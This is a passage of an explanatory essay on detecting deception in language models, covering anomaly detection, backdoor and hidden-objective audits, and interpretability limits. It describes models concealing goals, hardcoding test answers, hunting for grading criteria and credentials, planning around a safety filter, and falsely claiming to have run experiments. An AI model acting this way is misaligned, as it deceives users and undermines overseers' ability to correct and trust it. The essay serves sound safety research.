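1. Collect trusted inputs, which are situations where the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find an account of how the model's weights lead it to predict a diamond on these inputs. For a model that simulates physics, the account might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same.
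3. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, check whether the same account covers it. If a robber swaps in a fake between two video frames, the atoms did not stay the same, so the account fails and the detector raises a flag.

Looking only for unusual inputs could miss an ordinary message that the customer-service model handles in a strange way. It might also flag a very odd message that the model handles normally.

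*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) uses a toy network to show why an account of how a network makes its predictions needs no labels. The network predicts a diamond on camera if either of two parts is active. One part is active when the diamond is safe, and the other when a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it. A researcher who studies only trusted inputs will find the first part and its link to the output, but won't learn what the second part does. If someone tampers with the camera and the network predicts a diamond while the first part is inactive, something outside the researcher's account must have caused the prediction. The researcher can conclude this without labeling the first part "diamond is safe", because the check uses only the connections.

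An auditor could try the same thing with the eight unnamed modules. Suppose staff have checked 5,000 refusals, and the model still refuses in all of them when the auditor replaces the activity of every module except 2 and 5 with activity from unrelated messages. If a new refusal disappears under the same replacement, it depended on at least one of the other six modules, and the auditor can flag it. This check could miss a dishonest refusal that also relies on modules 2 and 5 but uses them differently, so practical detectors look at detailed patterns of activity.

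The trusted inputs may include a few bad cases that nobody noticed. The centre's proposal allows for this with a limit, ε, on their share. Suppose reason A explains 60% of the trusted cases, B explains 39.5% and C explains 0.5%, and the owner is confident that fewer than 1% are bad. A and B are each too common to be tampering, but C could be. The detector therefore accepts a new case that A or B explains and flags one that only C explains, even though C may be harmless.

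### An explanation that nobody has to read

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center dropped the requirement that people understand the explanation because they wanted an easier target. Their *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding an explanation people can follow is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all. Explaining one behaviour of a model with 175 billion parameters might take another 175 billion. Nobody could read an explanation that long, but a computer might be able to build it up during training as the model develops, and another program could use it to check new outputs. The researchers accept that they would still have to solve some of the same problems as other people who study the inside of networks.

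The explanation does not have to be a proof either. A proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, which is why small errors ruined some of the guarantees Gross and colleagues calculated. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations, which assume no structure exists except what someone has pointed out. For example, a person who knows of no pattern in the digits of π would estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, and should revise that estimate if someone finds a pattern.

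To compare explanations, the researchers count surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. They add the surprise in the explanation itself, roughly the number of yes-or-no facts that had to turn out a certain way, to the surprise that remains once someone has the explanation. Their example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs:

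| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate is an OR, and one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete, because a statement or its negation is always true. A computer could search for the explanation with the lowest total without anyone reading it.

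### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted the more specific goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly.

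The researchers conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a program match the accuracy of random sampling in the same time. They call this the matching sampling principle. The program is not allowed to assume that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. They expect such a program to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

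This would help with the problem of untested cases and requires no human concepts inside the network. But the results so far are for much simpler cases than a language model. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of the best is a method that beats sampling, on average, for simple networks with random weights. The same post lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as mostly set aside for now. Nobody at the centre has turned it into a precise conjecture.

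### Detectors on "quirky" language models

Other researchers have tested detectors without waiting for a theory of explanation. They treat unusual activity inside the model as a sign of an unusual mechanism.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names like Alice. If it instead contained one of 16 names like Bob, the models learned to follow a faulty rule that sometimes gives the right answer. The trusted inputs were easy questions with four of the Alice names. The detectors then had to tell Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions that contained twelve other names from each group.

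One of the main detectors measures how far the model's activity is from its average on trusted questions, relative to how much that activity normally varies, so a shift of 0.5 is large for a neuron that normally varies by 0.1 but small for one that varies by 5. Other detectors compare a question with the most similar trusted ones, count features that were never active on trusted questions, or estimate how much each attention head affects the answer.

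The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random Bob question as more anomalous than a random Alice question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are some of the results:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
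| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic, but success on one task or model did not carry over to others. Llama scored low on some other tasks because it never learned to treat the two groups of names differently. But it did learn the difference for populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor. The columns for the best detector overstate how well an auditor would do, since an auditor would have to pick a detector without knowing which questions were anomalous.

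Using several detectors may not help much. The scores of detectors based on activity were strongly correlated across tasks, at 0.97 and 0.99 in two comparisons. Detectors based on the effects of attention heads correlated less with these, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

One result on Mistral is encouraging for the vault problem. The detector based on distance from the average scored 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.79 where they would differ, so it was picking up something other than the answer. That could be the faulty rule, or just the type of name in the prompt. The names probably matter, since most tasks were easier in an earlier version that used only the names Alice and Bob.

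### Comparing outputs with trusted examples

The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gets much higher scores on a different test. It makes many small changes to a model's weights and records how the model's error changes on each trusted example and on the new output. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should tend to affect both. The method flags an output whose error has little correlation with the errors on trusted examples.

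They tested it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. In one case, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model to give a hostile reply whenever a user's biography suggested a software engineer. Their method scored 0.98, compared with 0.55 for measuring distance from average activity and 0.76 for the best of the older methods they tried. On a model trained to disguise its internal activity, their method scored 1.00 and the best older method scored 0.91.

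These backdoors are easier to notice than tampering in the vault, because the hostile reply looks nothing like a normal answer. In the vault, the outputs are the same and only the mechanism differs. Keenan and colleagues also report that their method separated the personas in another set of quirky models, which is closer to detecting tampering in the vault.

They argue that their method works because a backdoor has to use directions in the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, or else the damage would show up in ordinary tests. That is plausible for a hidden trigger, but if harmful behaviour uses the same mechanisms as normal behaviour, the method may have little to detect.

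### Unusual but harmless mechanisms

The centre's own researchers pointed out that a detector might flag cases where the diamond is safe. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, a new defence against a robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to stay on camera. A researcher who left the centre in January 2025 expects such false alarms all the time, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. Others at the centre expected them only in stranger situations. It is hard to say who is right without a working algorithm.

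The Alignment Research Center suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defence works, the diamond's safety explains both readings. A robber who steals the diamond has to fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore accept a new mechanism that affects both sensors through a common cause.

A later version of the idea removes some of the AI's actions and predicts what the sensors would then show. Half-finished tampering could leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Half-finished protection might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. The former researcher found a counterexample in which a robber tries to fool every camera and an honest AI defends them all. Removing half of the AI's actions lets the robber fool half of the cameras, so the honest AI appears to be tampering. The former researcher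 knew of no proposed solution.

False alarms may be acceptable for some uses. The customer-service company could send every flagged refusal to an employee, as long as there weren't too many.

### Harmful mechanisms that look normal

The opposite problem occurs when a harmful mechanism is already active on the trusted inputs. Suppose the customer-service model has learned to write whatever stops customers from complaining. Honest replies often do, so staff add many of them to the trusted set. Later the model writes "Your parcel left on Monday" to calm a customer whose parcel is still in the warehouse. The same mechanism produced the honest replies, so a detector may not flag the false one.

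The former researcher makes this objection about an AI that wants power. The AI cooperates during training and betrays people later, in both cases because doing so helps it gain power. The limit ε doesn't help, because it works only if bad reasons explain a small share of the trusted cases.

The centre replies that a good explanation should show why the outputs vary. On trusted inputs, the answers vary with what the model believes, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. In a betrayal, that decision changes. Jenner argues similarly that "the AI is pursuing its goals" is too shallow to count as an explanation. A better one would include the AI's reason for expecting a particular output to help, such as a belief that it can now take over.

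This reply depends on how detailed the account is. A more detailed one is more likely to distinguish a calming truth from a calming lie, but it will also distinguish more harmless cases from each other and so cause more false alarms. The former researcher doubts that there has to be a level of detail that avoids both problems. When a reader raised a related objection, Jenner agreed that cases people can't check need some extra ingredient. Interpretability is one candidate, so even with anomaly detection, people may still need to understand the model in the cases where deception would be hardest to spot.

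### Explaining the wrong things

The former researcher worries most about whether the search for explanations can investigate facts that may have a deeper explanation without wasting time on those that don't. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama" because the two words often appear together in its training data, and there is nothing more to find inside the model. "The model behaves well when asked to" might look like the same kind of plain fact, but the model could be planning to behave well only during testing.

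A search for explanations also has to avoid going beyond what the model has learned. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding any connection between the two. A search that rewards elegant explanations could use up its time deriving the law of gravity before it reaches anything relevant to deception.

In a 2026 response, a researcher who had returned to the centre said that its plan no longer depends on dividing effort in this way. The centre now aims to explain all of the model's learned computation. It would take as given only facts about the data, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack", and would prefer simple facts to complicated ones. "The model always behaves well" would be a very complicated fact about the data, because stating it requires describing the whole model.

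This is a clearer answer than the centre had before, but it makes the first step much more ambitious. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, the researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a better estimate. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the centre's executive director gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks there is a less than even chance that explaining a network's behaviour will be about as easy as producing it by training.

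### Choosing trusted inputs and interpreting flags

Even if a detector uses no human concepts, people have to choose the trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues point out that this requires trusting both the outputs and the mechanisms behind them. For example, a model that refuses refunds to anyone who writes in poor English will be correct for a bad reason when the customer has missed the deadline.

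Staff can't see the mechanism, but they can choose cases that rule out the bad reasons they know about. They could include refusals that differ from an accepted request only in the purchase date, and check that the model's decision changes with the date. These checks require knowledge of refunds and of how models go wrong, but not of the modules, and they can't rule out reasons nobody has thought of.

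The centre has also considered defining an anomaly as a disagreement with a slower model that people already trust. That would make the definition exact, but the detector would have to identify disagreements without running the slow model each time. The former researcher doubts that this is possible when the two models work very differently. A fast chess program and a search of every possible game may often choose the same move without sharing any internal steps.

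People also have to decide how unusual an output must be before the detector flags it. Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, a threshold that flags 5% of trusted examples. If the customer-service model handles a million ordinary messages a day, this threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day. If the model also gave 100 deceptive replies that day and the detector caught them all, only about one flag in 500 would point to a deceptive reply.

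A flag means only that the processing was unlike the trusted cases, so someone has to decide what to do about it. The company could block every flagged reply, which requires no interpretation but may block many good ones. It could also check the facts. If the model wrote that a parcel left on Monday, an employee can look up the parcel without knowing which module produced the claim. If the claim was false, the employee would still not know whether the model had made a mistake or deceived the customer.

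## What human-readable parts add to an audit

Named parts might help an investigator tell whether a model's false reply was a mistake or a deception. If a feature labelled "inventing a fact" was active when the model wrote "Your parcel left on Monday", the investigator would have some reason to suspect deception. Researchers have measured how useful such labels are by training hidden behaviours into models and checking whether auditors find the behaviours more often when they can inspect the models' internals.

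### Searching for planted behaviours

An early experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), used human auditors. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this objective when asked about it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only question the model. The result therefore doesn't separate the value of examining the weights from the value of reading the data. The same auditors can't repeat the audit with different tools, because they already know the answer.

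Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as arguing against AI regulation or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. Half the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained all the versions not to confess, some with a milder method and others with a stricter one.

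The auditor could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if a second model judged that any guess was right. These are the average success rates for some of the tools:

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many machine-written openings of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
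| Chat, and many machine-written prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and changes to the model's activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The two best tools in the table need no access to the model's internals. They work partly because a model that continues plain text, or writes the user's side of a conversation, tends to reproduce what it saw in training, which lets an auditor read some of the training data without having it. On models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, having the model continue plain text raised the success rate to 86.6%.

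Tools that inspect a model's internals helped less. On those same models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more strictly against confessing, the average success rate with these tools was 3 to 4 percentage points lower than with chat alone. Labelled features from sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Labelled features did help in one case, a model that opposed AI regulation. The auditor discovered this opposition in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with labelled features, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that only prompt the model, so the labels helped but weren't necessary.

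In another case, the auditor failed even though the labels were accurate. The model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing programs that returned the expected test answers. The auditor saw features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor could tell the topic from the label but had to guess what the model did wrong.

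A company can't use these success rates to judge how much to trust an alarm. All 56 models had something to find, so the experiment doesn't show how often the auditor would report a problem in a model that has none. The auditor also had ten guesses per audit, so it could be wrong nine times and still succeed. The rates also depend on what researchers plant. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor examined 163 models with planted biases and found racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. Without internal tools, the auditor's success correlated with how often a model put its bias into words (rank correlation 0.79).

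### When the model's own explanation is missing or false

Internal tools look unnecessary when a model readily explains its decisions, but an auditor would want them most when the explanation is false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and its hidden rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The researchers taught some models to explain their real rule, some to explain a false rule based on other fields, and some to give no explanation. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the other ninety.

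Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

largest gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information the tool gives about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already has from the ten decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. A tool that only repeats what the auditor knows has an *I* of zero and cannot help. A gain of 5 percentage points requires an *I* of at least 0.005 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

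When models gave true explanations of their decisions, those explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient-based methods, which estimate how strongly each input field affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Labelled features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues think this is because most tools mainly show what the input contains. A feature for "logging is off" can be active whenever logging is off, whether or not the model's rule depends on logging.

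The gradient methods did best, even though they didn't name anything inside the model. Their results were still easy to understand because the input fields already had names. This approach suits a form with ten fields better than a free-text message from a customer.

The rules in these models were artificial too. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma misread a short function called randomNum(max, min), saying it returns 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2 when it returns 2 to 11. The misleading parameter names caused the error, which Gemma made in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after an edit renamed them "a" and "b".

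The researchers collected many such edits and asked a strong language model to predict which ones had changed the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with tools that read the audited model's activity. None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool, a natural-language autoencoder, describes activity in ordinary sentences. It stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

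Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because training leaves traces that are out of place. If a model is keeping a secret word, that word may be active inside it when nothing in the conversation mentions it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't look out of place. Success on planted behaviours may therefore overstate how well these tools would find a real problem. The experiment is also limited because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see the result. A company would mostly use the tools on questions that no edit can settle, which may differ from the ones tested.

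### Named features in a developer's assessments

Anthropic has used internal evidence for questions of that sort in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic describes episodes from the model's training and from its use inside the company, in which features with names like these were active:

| Named feature | What the model was doing | What Anthropic concluded |
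| --- | --- | --- |
| "Strategic manipulation" | Searching files for the criteria used to grade its task | The episode deserved a person's attention |
| "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" | Emptying files because it had no tool to delete them | Training on the episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral |
| "Unsafe and risky code" | Searching a running program's memory for login credentials | The model represented the action as unsafe |
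| Several features for secrecy and policy violations | Planning a way around a safety filter that had blocked it | The model represented that it was avoiding a check, but not that doing so was wrong |

Anthropic found features for concepts such as deception by comparing the model's activity on pairs of texts that differed in the concept. It flagged training records in which a feature reached the top 1% of its usual range, and another model sorted these into groups. It then discarded groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about manipulation or writing a story with a manipulative character. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

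Anthropic also tested the "unsafe and risky code" feature by changing its activity. Lowering the activity made the model stop searching for credentials and do the task by ordinary means. Raising it also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. The label is a good guide to when the feature is active, but someone using it to predict the effect of more activity might have expected more unsafe code.

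In the last row of the table, the features for secrecy and policy violations seem to suggest guilt, but a second tool, which turns activity into sentences, described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. An auditor who saw only the feature names could have reached a harsher conclusion than the evidence supports.

By September, Anthropic was relying more on descriptions written in sentences. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an investigator model read conversations that monitoring had flagged, along with descriptions of the model's activity, and looked for differences between the two. In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. Its activity at those words was described as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

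The missing code tool is enough to show that the report was false. The internal description adds evidence on whether the model represented it as false, which is what the customer-service company wants to know about the parcel. That evidence is weaker because nobody can look up what a model represents the way an employee can look up a parcel. In its April card, Anthropic warned that a similar tool can produce false details, and it treated a concept as well supported only if it kept appearing, especially at several points in the text. In September, people reviewed the groups of findings, and Anthropic concluded that none indicated a significant problem with the model's goals.

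The results in both cards come from earlier versions of the models they describe. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training, so a label checked on an earlier version may be wrong for the released model.

### Unnamed groups as a starting point

In these assessments, software sorted the material into groups before people decided what the groups meant. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, take this further by using the model's internal processing to form the groups. They group a model's possible answers instead of its neurons:

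1. Give the model one prompt and sample several hundred different answers.
2. Represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, so that similar meanings have similar lists.
3. Estimate how much each internal feature active on the prompt contributed to each answer, by multiplying the feature's activity by its gradient. This gives every answer a second list.
4. Group answers that are similar on both lists.

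The last step has to decide how many groups to make. It looks for the grouping with the lowest cost:

cost = *H* + β [γ *D*(meaning) + (1 − γ) *D*(mechanism)]

The two *D* terms measure how much the answers within a group differ in meaning and in mechanism, and γ sets the balance between them. *H* is the entropy of the groups, which is 0 for a single group and rises as answers spread over more groups. A larger β favors more groups.

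Suppose an auditor samples 500 replies to "Where is my parcel?", and all of them say in different words that it left on Monday. Splitting them into two groups cannot lower *D*(meaning), because they all mean the same thing. But half of the replies depend mostly on features for the order record, and the other half on features for the customer's anger. If separating these halves lowers *D*(mechanism) from 5 to 2, and its weight γ is 0.5, the split reduces the total by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Having two equal groups adds only 0.69 in entropy, so the method makes the split.

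Neither group has a name yet. A person can read a few replies from each, look at the features that contributed most and suggest an explanation. The auditor can test it by changing the dispatch date in the record. If the explanation is right, the change should make replies like the first group's much less likely and leave the likelihood of the second group's about the same. The second group would then be a good place to look for false reassurance. An auditor who grouped the replies by meaning alone would have seen only 500 correct answers.

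Cho and colleagues tried the method on 300 ambiguous questions with an 8-billion-parameter model. In 94% of settings, it had a lower combined *D* than grouping by meaning alone or by mechanism alone. This is a weak test, because the combined *D* is part of what the method minimises. A more informative result is that groups which were clear in meaning were often poorly separated in mechanism, and vice versa. This means the model's internals provide information that its answers don't, although nobody has yet shown that auditors who start from these groups find more problems.

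### How readable parts mislead

People usually label a feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 of a million customer messages, and an auditor labels it "refund request" based on the top 20. The label is then based on 0.2% of the cases, all of them extreme. If the auditor checks 300 more at random and they all fit, the label is probably wrong for less than 1% of the cases. That could still be almost 100 messages, and safety problems are likely to be in unusual kinds of messages.

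A feature can also be inactive when its label implies it should be active. Barez and colleagues list this problem, called feature absorption, among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. For example, a general feature for refund requests might stay inactive on messages about disputed card payments because a more specific feature activates instead. Anyone watching only the general feature would miss those messages. Barez and colleagues also list instability, which means that retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features.

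Even if every label were accurate, much of the model would remain unlabeled. Anthropic's April features came from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. A sparse autoencoder also reproduces its layer's activity only approximately, and the part it misses has no labels. Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, and seeing many sensible labels could easily have that effect.

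The most basic objection is that a system made of parts people can read is not necessarily one they can read. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued this in a 2022 post, describing interpretability as not composable. The number of possible interactions between parts makes his claim plausible. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues divided up, about 205 components mattered at each position in the text. Even if every component had an accurate label, 20,910 pairs and more than 1.4 million groups of three might still interact.

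To combine a network's parts, an auditor needs a contract for each one that covers everything the other parts rely on. Accurate names are not enough, and parts with contracts would not need names. Engineers can build large systems from readable parts because those parts have contracts. For example, a programmer who uses a sorting function has to know only that the list comes back in order. A feature name such as "refund request" leaves out how active the feature becomes, what it does to other parts and what happens on messages it wasn't meant for.

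The objection is also weaker for audits of a single reply. To investigate one false reply, a person needs to understand only the parts that mattered for it and how they interacted. But the claim that a model never deceives users covers every combination of parts that any message could produce.

### What a "deception" module would show

Suppose the auditor of the customer-service model finds a module that matches deception. The module is active on replies that people have labelled deceptive, and ablating it makes the model stop giving those replies. Other people can predict both the activity and the effect of ablation from a short description of the module. The auditor would have learned that the model has machinery for deception, and where at least some of it is.

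That would not show that the model deceives customers. The same module might be active when the model reads a fraudulent email or explains a common scam, as Anthropic's features were when its models read or wrote about a concept. To refute the company's claim, the auditor needs one confirmed reply that deceived someone, and the module can help find it. If 100 of a million replies are deceptive, and 80 of those are among the 10,000 on which the module is most active, an auditor who reads replies from that group will find deception 80 times as often as one who picks replies at random.

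Internal evidence can also help show that a reply was deceptive and not just wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic reported analyses indicating that Claude Mythos 5 was aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they were transgressive. Someone who saw only the actions could have attributed them to carelessness.

If the auditor finds no deception module, there are many possible reasons besides honesty:

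- The machinery is in a layer that the auditor's tools don't cover, or in the activity that has no labels.
- It is spread over several modules, each of which also does harmless work.
- It was inactive on all the test messages.
- It has another label, such as "reassuring an upset customer".

How much a search that finds no deception should reassure an auditor depends on how often such searches find deception when it exists. If the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden deceptive behaviour, and the search would find one 58% of the time (the best average rate in *AuditBench*) and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.042 / 0.942, or about 4.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues had an average success rate of only 22.2% on the models that were hardest to audit, which would lower the chance only to about 8%. Both figures are probably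 too optimistic if planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones. Repeating the search helps less than it seems, because the method may miss the same behaviour every time.

A confirmed case of deception can therefore establish that a model deceives, while a failed search only makes deception less likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accordingly claims that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely", not that hidden problems are absent. Misalignment here means goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended. The report supports this claim with separate arguments based on experience with earlier models, how its models were trained and tests of the finished models. It also argues that catastrophic harm would probably be mitigated if some misalignment went unnoticed, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests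 more often than Anthropic believes.

The customer-service company could similarly say that a particular search found no deception, rather than that the model never deceives users. It could also give the share of planted deceptive behaviours that the same search found in comparable models.
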